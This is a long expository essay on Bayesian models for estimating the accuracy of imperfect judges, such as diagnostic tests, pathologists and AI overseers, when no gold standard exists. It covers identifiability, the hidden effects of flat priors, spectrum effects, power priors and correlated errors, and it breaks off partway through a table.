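Gustafson compares three models for two imperfect tests. Model A has one group and independent errors, with five unknowns and three free numbers in the data. Model B, from Hui and Walter, has two groups, with six unknowns and six free numbers. Model C also has two groups but allows the tests' errors to be related, which adds two unknowns for a total of eight.

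An analyst can therefore reach Model B from Model A or Model C. Starting from A, the analyst expands the model by splitting the sample, which adds information about where each item came from. Starting from C, the analyst contracts the model by setting the two dependence terms to zero. This adds no information, and the analyst may do it only because the data can't estimate those terms.

Expansion works only if the groups really differ. Gustafson points out that the split would be a "free lunch" if coin flips decided who went into which group. He was surprised by how large the difference has to be. He took two tests with sensitivities of 0.80 and specificities of 0.75 and 0.90, an average prevalence of 0.30 and 2,000 people. When the groups' prevalences differed by 0.10, the typical error in the estimated average prevalence was about 0.12, which was about twice the error at a difference of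 0.20 and perhaps large enough to make the study futile.

He then kept the difference at 0.20 and increased the correlation between the tests' errors, up to 0.5, while still assuming independence in the analysis. The estimates got worse, but generally by less than when the prevalences were brought close together. This ranking may not hold for much larger studies, because the error from similar prevalences shrinks as data accumulate, provided the prevalences differ at all, while the bias from wrongly assuming independence remains.

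Adding more groups doesn't make the model with related errors identifiable either. Three groups supply nine free numbers for the model's nine unknowns, but *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models* (Gustafson, 2009) cites a proof by Hanson and Johnson that the model is still nonidentifiable. Counting unknowns can therefore show that a design fails but can't prove that it works.

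In a 2009 report, Gustafson works out what the posterior of a nonidentifiable model becomes with unlimited data. In the models he had studied, it was generally narrower than people might expect. The data often rule out many values even when they can't single one out, and the prior then only determines how probability is spread over the remaining values. Gustafson doesn't conclude that analysts should avoid nonidentifiable models.

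### Why a flat prior is not neutral

An analyst who distrusts expert opinion may be tempted to use a uniform prior for each unknown, on the grounds that it favours no value. For sensitivity and specificity, a uniform prior from 0 to 1 says something quite specific. Each has a mean of one half, so the judge's expected accuracy is

prevalence × 0.5 + (1 − prevalence) × 0.5 = 0.5

at any prevalence. A judge does worse than chance when sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1, and with two independent uniform priors the probability of that is also one half. Nobody believes this of domain experts.

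Excluding judges who are worse than chance raises the expected accuracy only to two thirds. If half the answers are flawed, the prior then gives only a 4% chance that an expert is right more than 90% of the time.

Flat priors can also determine the answer to a study's main question by themselves. Suppose the analyst describes each judge by a single accuracy, gives both accuracies a uniform prior from 0.5 to 1, and assumes independent errors. Because the prior treats the two judges alike, the probability that the overseer is more accurate than the expert will come out at 50%. In the running example, the probability that the overseer's accuracy is at least 0.85 will be about 62%. Even unlimited data would not change either figure. A reader could easily mistake these figures for findings, although someone who preferred a different "neutral" prior would get different figures.

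A flat prior does much less harm when the study design provides enough information. Hartnack and colleagues used uniform priors, which they call minimally informative, for every quantity except PCR's specificity. Their prior for specificity peaked at 99% and had 95% of its weight above 90%. When they replaced it with a uniform prior, the antigen test's estimated sensitivity rose only from 82.7% to 84.4%. The assumption of constant sensitivity probably mattered far more than any of these priors.

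### What recent AI evaluation papers assume

Researchers who use language models to judge other models' answers face a closely related problem, in which the AI judge replaces the overseer and human labels replace expert labels. Several recent papers correct for the judge's errors without an explicit informative prior on the humans' accuracy, but each method still relies on an assumption about that accuracy.

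In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled examples. They then correct the share of answers that the judge accepts, using the same formula that gave the prevalence of *Strongyloides*. Their confidence interval allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates but not for human error, because they treat human evaluation as the truth and assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements.

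Suppose an AI model answers correctly 80% of the time, and humans correctly judge 90% of its correct answers and 90% of its incorrect ones. The humans will call 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 74% of the answers correct. With enough human-labelled examples, the corrected estimate also converges to 74%, and its interval narrows around that wrong value. The correction amounts to using a prior that puts all its weight on humans being perfectly accurate.

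*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a range. The method starts from a uniform prior, updates it with human-labelled examples, and allows only values inside the resulting 75% interval. If humans had marked 20 answers as failures and the judge had caught 16 of them, its sensitivity would have to lie between about 0.67 and 0.87. The restriction lowered the average squared error by up to roughly 9% compared with other methods that don't divide the answers into groups. Taking the two intervals at face value, the chance that both of the judge's true error rates lie inside them is only 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for less variable estimates. They also treat the human labels as coming from an "oracle", the same assumption that Lee and colleagues make.

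Choi and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also treat human labels as correct in their main analysis, but an appendix drops the assumption. If the humans' error rates are known, the analyst can reverse the calculation above:

(0.74 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80.

The result is 0.77 if the analyst assumes that the humans are right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer, and 0.84 if the analyst assumes 85%. Fixing the rates in this way amounts to using a prior that puts all its weight on those values. The appendix also covers estimating the rates from adjudicated examples, but that requires an assumption about the adjudicators' accuracy. Choi and colleagues say that if nothing is known about the humans' reliability, a single label per answer generally can't determine the model's accuracy without further assumptions.

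The fourth paper, on BayesJudge, is also from October 2026 and is the only one of the four with an explicit prior on human raters. Zhang and colleagues let raters choose between response A, response B and a tie. Their prior makes a rater more likely to report the true verdict than either alternative. This is a weak condition, since a rater who is right 40% of the time and makes each of the two mistakes 30% of the time would satisfy it. The expected accuracy depends on the weights in the prior. It is 50% if the true verdict gets twice the weight of each alternative, and 80% if it gets eight times the weight.

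The choice of judges also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues tested their model on ratings of text summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers, predicting each person's withheld ratings from everyone else's. Adding an AI judge to the human ratings raised the accuracy of predictions for the experts from 43.7% to 65.3%, but lowered it for the crowdworkers from 68.9% to 42.3%. They explain that the crowd majority dominates the inferred consensus when only humans are included, while the AI judge pulls it towards the experts' idea of quality. An evaluator who uses such a model to avoid a prior on expert accuracy is therefore still deciding, by choosing the judges, whose idea of quality is treated as the truth.

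### The reply from users of informative priors

Analysts who use informative priors can accept the arithmetic of the bound and still find a range of 0.58 to 0.98 too wide to help someone decide whether to rely on an AI-assisted overseer. The range includes overseers who are barely better than a coin toss and overseers who rarely err. Whoever makes the decision will probably rely on a private guess about the experts' accuracy, which nobody else can examine.

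They can also point out that the alternatives are priors too. A floor of 0.90 gives zero probability to an expert accuracy of 0.89. Hui and Walter's design gives zero probability to any difference in error rates between the groups. Branscum, Cheng and Lee (2015), in *Testing Hypotheses about Medical Test Accuracy*, discuss such constraints and informative priors as alternative ways to make up for the same lack of information. An informative prior at least allows for some doubt, although they acknowledge that it influences the results even in large samples.

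This reply is right about hard constraints such as perfect humans or equal error rates, which are usually stronger than what anyone believes. It is less convincing against a floor, which leaves open how likely the values above it are, whereas a beta prior assigns a density to each of them. A panel that is sure experts exceed 80% may have no real opinion on whether 85% is more likely than 95%. The floor doesn't have to be certain either. If the panel is 95% sure that expert accuracy is at least 0.80, then the overseer's accuracy lies between 0.58 and 0.98 with at least 95% probability, ignoring sampling error.

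An analyst can also combine the two approaches. With two groups of AI answers, the analyst can replace the assumption of equal error rates with a prior that allows the overseer's sensitivity to differ by, say, 10 or 20 points between a weaker and a stronger model. Prior information can also tighten the bound, since much of its width comes from allowing the overseer to repeat all of the expert's mistakes or none of them. If the analyst assumes that the overseer repeats between 10% and 70% of those mistakes, a floor of 0.80 on expert accuracy puts the overseer's accuracy between 0.70 and 0.94 instead of between 0.58 and 0.98.

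## Whether accuracy measured elsewhere holds for the items being scored

Most evidence about expert accuracy comes from other settings, such as an exam, another team's study, or last year's labels. An analyst who bases a prior on this evidence assumes that the experts' error rates hold for the answers being scored.

People who measure judges often assume that accuracy measured on one set of items holds for another. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* tells readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as inherently stable "for all intents and purposes", though it concedes that study design and population can change them indirectly. The argument for stability is that sensitivity depends only on the flawed items and specificity only on the sound ones, so adding sound items changes neither. This is correct if the added items are like the ones already there.

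Critics answer that they rarely are. They hold that an accuracy figure describes a particular expert judging a particular kind of item under particular working conditions, and that it may change when any of these does. Difficulty, the share of flawed answers, the time allowed, the experts' specialty, tools, pay and stakes can all differ. An AI's wrong answers may also be more fluent than the mistakes researchers used to test the experts.

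### Borderline cases

*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces the idea of stable error rates to Ledley and Lusted, who thought that sensitivity and specificity depended on the nature of a disease and not on the population tested. It explains that this is false because most tests divide a continuous scale at a cut-off and because populations differ in how severe their cases are.

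A test's accuracy can vary with the cases it is used on, which is known as the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why. Every measurement has some error, but a small error changes the verdict only for cases near the cut-off, so a test's accuracy depends on how many of the cases lie near it.

They imagine a doctor reading two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. One compared infected patients from a hospital clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The other tested the general population, and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients are infected, a positive result is right 78% of the time based on the first report's figures, but only 50% of the time based on the second's.

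AI answers can be borderline too. A made-up quotation is an obvious flaw once someone looks it up, whereas a conclusion that slightly overstates its evidence is close to acceptable. Experts who score well on a test of clearly flawed and clearly sound answers, similar to the test in the hospital report, will probably do worse on the answers in between.

### Stomach biopsies in two countries

*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) measured a large spectrum effect in human judges. The researchers took stomach biopsies from 106 people with indigestion in Portugal and 102 in Mozambique. The same experienced pathologists examined both sets under a microscope for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach. A DNA test served as the reference standard. The pathologists found 100 of 104 infections in the Portuguese samples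 (96.2%) but only 63 of 95 in the Mozambican ones (66.3%).

Lunet and colleagues suggest that the Mozambican infections were lighter. Among infections that both methods detected, 20.6% were mild in Mozambique, compared with 5.0% in Portugal. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody could grade the density of bacteria on slides where the pathologists saw none. The DNA methods also differed between the two countries. Lunet and colleagues argue that if the Mozambican method missed some infections, the pathologists' true sensitivity there was even lower.

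A prior based on the Portuguese results would have been badly wrong for Mozambique. The Portuguese counts give a beta prior with 95% of its weight between 0.91 and 0.98. The pathologists called 63.7% of the Mozambican patients infected. An analyst who corrected this figure with the Portuguese sensitivity, assuming no false positives, would estimate that 66% were infected, but the DNA test found 93%.

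Smaller effects seem to be common. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) found, in data on 1,781 women, that the sensitivity or specificity of cervical smear tests varied with the woman's age, the study setting and the result of a test for human papillomavirus. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) found that accuracy varied significantly with prevalence in eight of 23 meta-analyses. The other 15 showed no significant effect, which gives some support to the view that error rates are stable, although a meta-analysis can easily be too small to detect an effect.

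Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common. Usher-Smith and colleagues put the drop at 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point of prevalence. If the same held for expert labels, a specificity of 0.95 measured where 10% of answers were flawed would fall to between 0.85 and 0.93 where 30% were. Leeflang and colleagues found no consistent pattern for sensitivity, but sensitivity rose with prevalence in a larger pool of nearly 7,000 accuracy studies. Prevalence probably reflects differences between patients more than it affects accuracy directly. Leeflang and colleagues still advise clinicians to use it to choose studies that match their situation, and an evaluator could use the share of flawed answers in the same way.

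### How expert accuracy varies with the items

In the breast biopsy study mentioned earlier, pathologists matched a reference panel 75.3% of the time. The researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases. Of the 240 slides, 30% were atypia and another 30% were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. In *Variability in Pathologists’ Interpretations of Individual Breast Biopsy Slides*, Elmore, Nelson and colleagues (2016) reweighted the same pathologists' readings to reflect the usual mix of biopsies and estimated how often the panel would confirm a diagnosis. The figure for American women in their fifties was 92.3%, according to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*.

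Either figure could be used in a prior. In the running example, an expert accuracy of 0.753 is too low to fit the data if the expert and the overseer err independently, while 0.923 implies an overseer accuracy of 0.83.

Items have to match in difficulty within each broad category, as well as in the mix of categories. The pathologists were right about 87% of the benign slides and 96% of the invasive cancers. Most biopsies are benign, so a realistic mix of those rates would average less than 92.3%. The reweighting must also have given more weight to the easier benign slides. Similarly, an evaluator who matches the share of flawed answers still has to check whether the flaws are equally hard to find.

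Labels for rare conditions can also be poor even when average accuracy is high. At the usual mix of cases, the panel would confirm only about 38% of atypia diagnoses, because atypia is rare enough that misread benign slides outnumber the real cases. "Flawed" labels likewise become less reliable when few AI answers are flawed.

Case difficulty made more difference than specialism in this study. Pathologists matched the panel on 81% of the cases they rated as easier and 62% of those they rated as harder. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched it 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five.

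Chew and colleagues found a similar pattern when four people judged whether one sentence followed from another. They estimated that the log-odds of an error had a standard deviation of 0.74 between items, 0.30 between labellers and 0.22 between labelling rounds. A typical label had about an 18% chance of being wrong. That chance rose to 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to 23% for a labeller one standard deviation worse than average.

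Chew and colleagues found that ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error of other items. This ratio is partly circular, because they identified the ambiguous items from the labels themselves and treated the consensus as the truth. Sentence length and word overlap did not predict errors, so an evaluator probably can't match two sets of items for difficulty by comparing how the text looks.

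If expert labels follow the same pattern, testing other experts on similar items gives a better prior than testing the same experts on different items. But the four labellers were too few to show how much people differ, and were not domain experts. The 28 radiologists described earlier differed widely in sensitivity even on the same mammograms.

### Working conditions and expectations

The pathologists in the biopsy study saw one slide per case. The ASCO Post notes that in practice they often look at several slides, use special stains or get a second opinion, so their everyday accuracy may be higher. Conversely, experts whose accuracy was measured when they could run code or look up references may be less accurate when they label AI answers without being able to do so.

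Instructions may also affect accuracy. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that reviewers who assess several criteria at once can judge each one less well. A prior based on experts who only looked for errors could therefore be too high for experts who also have to rate style and usefulness. Pay and stakes may have similar effects, but none of these studies varied them.

Experts may also look less carefully when they expect few flaws. One of the clinicians in the study by Recchia and colleagues seemed to become more accurate after learning that the AI was usually wrong. In the pooled medical studies, sensitivity rose with prevalence, which is consistent with this, but more severe disease in high-prevalence settings would explain the rise equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the flaws the same and change only how often they appear.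 This is easy with AI answers but hard in a hospital, where researchers would have to slip hundreds of test cases into a pathologist's normal work.

### Errors in machine-written text

How often experts catch machine errors depends heavily on the kind of error. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. The clinicians in Recchia's study caught only 44% of GPT-4's wrong answers to exam questions. Misheard words often make a sentence look odd, whereas GPT-4's mistakes came with a fluent argument. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to notice, because the reader has to recognise that something is missing. A prior based on correcting dictation would be too optimistic for an evaluation of persuasive or incomplete answers.

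Researchers who plant errors also decide how hard those errors are. Xi and colleagues had two AI models insert errors that undermined the main claims of machine-learning papers. They then discarded any error that was invalid or misplaced, or that the model that inserted it judged too easy or could find again. 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 7% of GPT-5's passed these filters. Human checkers confirmed that 90% and 97% of a sample from the final set were real errors.

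Suppose experts would catch 40% of the errors that survive such a filter and 90% of the rest. If 7% of errors survive, the experts' sensitivity is 40% on the benchmark but 87% on the full set of errors. An evaluator should find out how a benchmark's designers filtered its errors before taking a prior from it.

### Giving old data less weight

The usual way to express doubt about whether old data still apply is a power prior. The analyst raises the likelihood of the past data to a power w between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by a starting prior. For counts of right and wrong labels, this amounts to multiplying each count by w. With a flat starting prior, the result is

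Beta(1 + w × right labels, 1 + w × wrong labels).

The earlier example that counted each test item as a quarter of an item used the same idea.

Suppose an organisation has reviewed 500 past expert labels and upheld 460 of them. At full weight, these labels give a prior of Beta(461, 41). At a weight of 0.1, they count as 46 right labels and 4 wrong ones, and the prior is Beta(47, 5). The table shows what each prior implies for the overseer in the running example if the two judges err independently.

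| Use of the 500 labels | Beta prior (α, β) | Expert accuracy: mean (95% range) | Overseer accuracy implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 461, 41 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.83 (0.82–0.86) |
| Weight 0.5 | 231, 21 | 0.92 (0.88–0.95) | 0.84 (0.81–0.87) |
| Weight 0.1 | 47, 5 | 0.90 (0.81–0.97) | 0.85 (0.80–0.95) |
| Weight 0.1, with the odds of error doubled | 43.6, 8.4 | 0.84 (0.73–0.93) | 0.91 (0.83–1.00) |

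Discounting the data by 90% makes the prior much wider but hardly moves its centre. The small drop from 0.92 to 0.90 comes from the flat starting prior, which adds two imaginary labels, one right and one wrong. If the new answers are harder and experts are right only 80% of the time, the discounted prior is still badly wrong, because it assigns a probability of under 2% to an accuracy of 0.80 or less.

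A discount therefore deals with doubt about an accuracy figure, but a known bias needs its own correction. In the last row, the evaluator has evidence that the new answers double the odds of an expert error. Correcting for this lowers the experts' accuracy from 0.92 to 0.85 before the discount and reverses the result, so that the overseer now looks more accurate than the expert. The figure also needs correcting if the organisation reviewed only disputed labels or skipped those on which experts agreed, because no weight can remove the bias this creates.

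Choosing w is also difficult. Analysts sometimes estimate it from how well the old and new results agree, but, as with the language-model priors, one expert label per item is too little data for that, so they must choose w by judgement. A fixed weight also gives strange results for large sources. At a weight of 0.1, a record of 50,000 labels would count as 5,000, although a bigger record from the same place is no better evidence that the new answers are similar.

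### Learning from the spread between studies

A hierarchical model avoids this problem by including the variation in expert accuracy between studies. Under the model, each study has its own true accuracy, drawn from a common distribution. The analyst estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from the past studies. The prior for a new evaluation is the distribution of a further draw, allowing for uncertainty about the centre and spread.

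Variation in expert accuracy between studies limits how informative past data can be, however much there is. Suppose accuracy averages 0.90 across studies, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The formula that turned a panel's range into a beta prior gives an equivalent sample size of 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² − 1, or 35. Even if the past studies covered a million labels, the prior for the next study would be about as informative as 35 items.

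In the five sets of expert verdicts from Recchia and colleagues, sensitivity ranged from 0.44 to 0.98. Pooling all 810 flawed items as if they came from one study gives a sensitivity of 0.82, with a 95% range from about 0.79 to 0.84. A rough hierarchical calculation on the log-odds scale gives much wider ranges for a sixth set, about 0.2 to 0.99 for sensitivity and about 0.8 to nearly 1 for specificity. The true uncertainty is greater still because there are only five sets. In these data, the experts' ability to recognise sound answers carries over fairly well from one set to another, while their ability to catch flaws hardly carries over.

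The model assumes that the new study is no more like one past study than another. That assumption is wrong for an evaluator scoring GPT-4's medical answers, because the medical exam questions are more relevant than the buggy computer programs. The model can include features such as the subject or whether the flaws were planted, but five studies are too few to estimate many such effects. The model also can't correct a fault that all the past studies share. If they all tested experts on clear-cut items, the estimated centre of the distribution would be too high for harder ones.

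### A study that would settle the question

The most direct test uses the evaluation's own items. After the experts have labelled the answers under the study's normal conditions, the evaluator draws a random sample and establishes the truth by a stronger method, such as running a program on many inputs or tracing a factual claim to the original records. The sample must include answers on which the expert and the overseer agreed, and whoever establishes the truth should not see either verdict.

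A sample of 100 answers would usually be enough to tell an expert accuracy of 0.80 from the 0.92 in the old records, but not 0.88 from 0.92. The evaluator can use the results at full weight because they come from the same experts, items and conditions as the evaluation.

To learn why accuracy changed, the evaluator could also mix some of the source's items in with the new ones. If the experts score 92% on the source's items and 80% on the new ones, the difference in items caused the drop. If they score 80% on both, the people or the working conditions are the more likely cause. Knowing the cause would help later evaluators decide which old records to trust.

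For some answers, such as a legal argument that no court has tested, no method is clearly better than an expert's judgement. The evaluator then can't check whether accuracy measured elsewhere holds for these answers, and has to defend both the correction for bias and the width of the prior as judgement calls.

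## How a prior on shared errors is written and elicited

An analyst who knows the experts' accuracy exactly still cannot work out the overseer's accuracy from the experts' verdicts alone. In the running example, the overseer and the expert agree on 78% of answers. Even if the expert is right on exactly 85% of all answers, the overseer's accuracy also depends on p, the share of the expert's errors that the overseer repeats.

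| Share of the expert's errors that the overseer repeats (p) | Overseer accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.10 (independent errors) | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.63 |

An evaluator who assumes that errors are independent puts all the prior probability on one row of this table, even if they chose the prior for expert accuracy carefully.

### Covariance and its limits

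Statisticians usually describe shared errors with a covariance. Take only the truly flawed answers. If the two judges err independently, the share that both of them flag is the product of their sensitivities. The covariance is the difference between the actual share and that product:

share of flawed answers both flag = expert sensitivity × overseer sensitivity + covariance.

A positive covariance also adds the same amount to the share that both judges miss, and lowers the two shares that only one of them flags. Sound answers have their own covariance, which works the same way with specificities. These two covariances raise the number of unknowns from five to seven.

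The sensitivities limit how large or small the covariance can be. With an expert sensitivity of 0.85 and an overseer sensitivity of 0.90, the product is 0.765. Both judges can't flag more than 85% of the flaws, because the expert flags only 85%, so the covariance is at most 0.085. They must both flag at least 75%, because the expert misses 15% and the overseer 10%, so it is at least −0.015. In general, for sensitivities S₁ and S₂,

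max(0, S₁ + S₂ − 1) − S₁S₂ ≤ covariance ≤ min(S₁, S₂) − S₁S₂.

If p now stands for the share of the expert's missed flaws that the overseer also misses, the conversion is

covariance = (1 − expert sensitivity) × (p − (1 − overseer sensitivity)).

In the example, a p of 0.10 gives a covariance of 0, and a p of 0.40 gives 0.045. The upper limit of 0.085 corresponds to a p of 0.67, because an overseer who misses 10 flaws in 100 can repeat at most 10 of the expert's 15 misses.

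A covariance is hard to interpret without knowing its limits. If the expert's specificity is 0.99 and the overseer's is 0.97, the covariance on sound answers can't exceed 0.0097, even if the overseer repeats all of the expert's false alarms. Wang, Dendukuri and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling conditional dependence among multiple diagnostic tests*, therefore also report a relative dependence. For a positive covariance, this is the covariance divided by its maximum. For tests with specificities this high, they set the covariance on healthy people to zero because it could hardly affect the results.

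### The refugee survey with dependent tests

The 1995 analysis of *Strongyloides* among Cambodian refugees assumed that the stool examination and serology erred independently. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, reanalysed the data without that assumption. They reasoned that a heavy infection puts more parasites in the stool, making it easier to see under a microscope. If heavy infections are also easier for serology to detect, the two tests will tend to catch and miss the same people.

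Their model had seven unknowns and the data supplied three free numbers, so it needed informative priors on at least four quantities. They kept the earlier priors for the two sensitivities and two specificities. They had no useful information about the covariances, so they gave each a uniform prior from zero to its maximum.

| | Assuming independence | With uniform priors on the covariances |
|---|---|---|
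| Prevalence | 0.76 (0.52–0.91) | 0.85 (0.54–0.99) |
| Stool sensitivity | 0.31 (0.22–0.44) | 0.27 (0.19–0.39) |
| Serology sensitivity | 0.89 (0.80–0.95) | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) |
| Serology specificity | 0.67 (0.36–0.95) | 0.67 (0.30–0.93) |

The estimated prevalence rose because the evidence for serology's sensitivity had weakened. That evidence came from the 40 people with a positive stool examination, nearly all of whom were also positive on serology. If the two tests tend to catch the same infections, those 40 people were easy cases, and serology probably misses more of the other infections. More of the people who tested negative must then have been infected.

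Dendukuri and Joseph also fixed the covariances at particular values. The median prevalence was 0.77 with the covariances at zero, about the same as in the original analysis, and 0.91 with them at their maximum, or 0.95 in a second model described below. Fixing them at the middle of their range gave almost the same medians as the uniform priors, with somewhat narrower intervals. A uniform prior therefore had much the same effect on the central estimate as assuming that the tests shared half the maximum possible error.

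Specialists also disagreed about serology's specificity, so Dendukuri and Joseph ran the analysis separately for each side. Pessimists put specificity between 35 and 70%, which gave a 95% interval for prevalence of 53 to 99%. Optimists put it between 70 and 100%, which gave an interval of 76 to 99%. Dendukuri and Joseph concluded that at least half the refugees were almost certainly infected and that prevalence could be as high as 99%.

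They stressed that priors need to be elicited carefully when only two tests are available, but wrote that elicitation for the properties of diagnostic tests "remains to be addressed". Later work often kept the uniform prior. In *Bayesian Meta-Analysis of the Accuracy of a Test for Tuberculous Pleuritis*, Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues (2012) used it for the covariances in each of 11 studies. Wang's group asked clinicians which tests were likely to be correlated, but not how strongly, and used uniform priors for the strength of the correlation.

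### What the uniform prior assumes about overseers

A uniform prior on the covariance implies a specific rate of shared errors, even though it looks neutral. With sensitivities of 0.85 for the expert and 0.90 for the overseer, the prior mean of the covariance is 0.0425. At that value, the overseer repeats about 38% of the expert's errors on flawed answers, almost four times the 10% expected under independence. The prior puts 95% of its weight on shares between 11% and 65%. These figures follow from the limits on the covariance, not from anything known about experts or overseers.

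The effect on the result can be larger than the 38% suggests. Suppose the analyst fixes the expert's sensitivity and specificity at 0.85, gives the overseer's sensitivity and specificity flat priors, and gives both covariances uniform priors from zero to their maximum. With unlimited data in the same proportions as the running example, the overseer's median accuracy would be about 0.75, with a 95% range from 0.65 to 0.87. The same data and expert accuracy give 0.90 under independence. The probability that the overseer's accuracy is at least 0.85 would be only about 8%, even though this is true under independence.

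The median is this low because shared errors and low overseer accuracy reinforce each other. With agreement fixed at 78%, more shared errors mean a less accurate overseer. A less accurate overseer can repeat more of the expert's errors, which raises the maximum covariance and, with it, the middle of the prior. At an overseer accuracy of 0.75, the overseer repeats about 60% of the expert's errors.

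An evaluator could well believe in that much overlap if both judges read the same persuasive answer. But the evaluator should state that belief so that others can challenge it, and one who chose the uniform prior to avoid taking a position might not realise how much it had lowered the result.

### Models that explain why errors coincide

Two judges may make the same errors because some items are harder than others. A random-effects model includes this directly. It gives each item a hidden score, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which might represent how visible a flaw is. The probability that a judge flags a flawed item is then

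Φ(a + b × score),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a sets the judge's general level, and b sets how strongly the score affects the judge. Given the score, the judges err independently. Their errors are related overall because they face the same score on each item. The judge's average sensitivity is Φ(a ÷ √(1 + b²)).

If b = 1 for both judges and average sensitivity is 0.85 for the expert and 0.90 for the overseer, the expert would catch 93% of flaws of average visibility and the overseer 96%. For flaws one standard deviation less visible, they would catch 68% and 79%. Across all flaws, the overseer would miss about 29% of those the expert misses.

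This was Dendukuri and Joseph's second model for the refugees, in which the score represented the severity of infection. It gave a median prevalence of 0.82. It needs priors on a and b instead of on the covariance, and b is hard to ask a specialist about. Dendukuri and Joseph chose the centre of b's prior by setting the covariance to the middle of its range, a choice they called arbitrary.

Two related models are useful when there are more judges. The latent trait model keeps the same hidden score but gives each judge a separate b. The multivariate probit model gives each judge a separate hidden score for each item, and the judge flags the item if that score is above zero. The analyst puts a prior on the correlations between judges' scores.

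*Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in simulations with five tests and shows that priors on b can be much stronger than they look. A uniform prior from 0 to 5, which had been recommended as vague, implies a median correlation of 0.78 between two tests' hidden scores, with a 95% range from 0.05 to 0.95. At the median, if the two judges had sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the overseer would repeat about 45% of the expert's misses. Another prior in use, a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 1, implies a median correlation of 0.23, at which the same overseer would repeat about 17% of the misses.

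For the probit model, Cerullo and colleagues used the LKJ prior, a standard distribution for tables of correlations. It is symmetric around zero, and a single parameter, η, controls how tightly it concentrates there. The spread for each correlation also depends on the number of judges. At η = 1.5, 95% of the prior probability lies between −0.71 and 0.71 with five judges, and between −0.88 and 0.88 with two. An evaluator who copies η from a study with more judges would therefore be using a wider prior than that study did.

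The probit model did better overall, particularly with a prior that forced only some of the correlations to be positive. When the correlations varied widely between pairs and there were 3,000 people, the latent trait model did worse than a model that ignored dependence. Wrong correlations mattered less when the tests' sensitivities were high, because nearly every diseased person then tested positive. By analogy, the choice of dependence model should matter more to an evaluator when the flaws are subtle and experts miss many of them.

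The choice between these models matters much less with one expert and one overseer. Once the two judges' sensitivities are fixed, a single number determines how their verdicts on flawed answers overlap, and it can be expressed as a covariance, a correlation or p. The models then differ mainly in their priors on that number, so an evaluator can convert any of these priors to a prior on p and check whether it is believable.

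Two judges can also share errors because they rely on the same evidence. Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang, in *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables*, point out that tests based on different biological phenomena measure different hidden quantities, each of which is only an indicator of the disease. Similarly, an overseer and an expert who both check only whether a cited source exists may miss the same misquotation, while an expert who reads the source would catch it. An evaluator who knows how each judge works can use that knowledge to decide whether p should be high or low.

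### Why the data can't choose between the models

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show that estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased when the model has the wrong form of dependence. They warn that fitting several models and keeping the one that fits best may not solve this, because comparisons of fit may not identify the right form when there are few tests. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports from this literature that two common forms are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

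With only two judges, the fit can be exactly the same. In both rows below, the expert's sensitivity and specificity are 0.85, and 100 of the 400 answers are flawed.

| Overseer sensitivity | Overseer specificity | Covariance (flawed and sound) | Both flag | Only expert flags | Only overseer flags | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 81 | 49 | 39 | 231 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.0525 | 81 | 49 | 39 | 231 |

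The first overseer catches 90 of the 100 flaws and the second catches only 60, but the two rows fit the data equally well by any measure.

Adding more judges doesn't remove the problem. Wang and colleagues simulated five tests, which is enough to estimate all the unknowns in each of their models. In one case, the true prevalence was 0.40 and errors were related among the first four tests. A model with the correct structure estimated 0.445, with an interval that included the true value. A model that allowed dependence within the wrong groups of tests estimated 0.29, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.36. The model that assumed independence happened to estimate 0.40. Wang and colleagues think it did well here because most of the simulated correlations were small, and they caution that it won't usually do better than a wrong dependence model.

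They then analysed five tests for tuberculosis in 749 South African children. Clinicians expected culture, smear microscopy and a DNA test called Xpert to share errors, because all three use the same sputum sample. They also expected a skin test to be related to these three, but not the chest X-ray, which works differently.

| Model | Prevalence | Sensitivity of culture |
|---|---|---|
| All tests independent | 0.17 | 0.97 |
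| Dependence that contradicts the clinicians | 0.19 | 0.79 |
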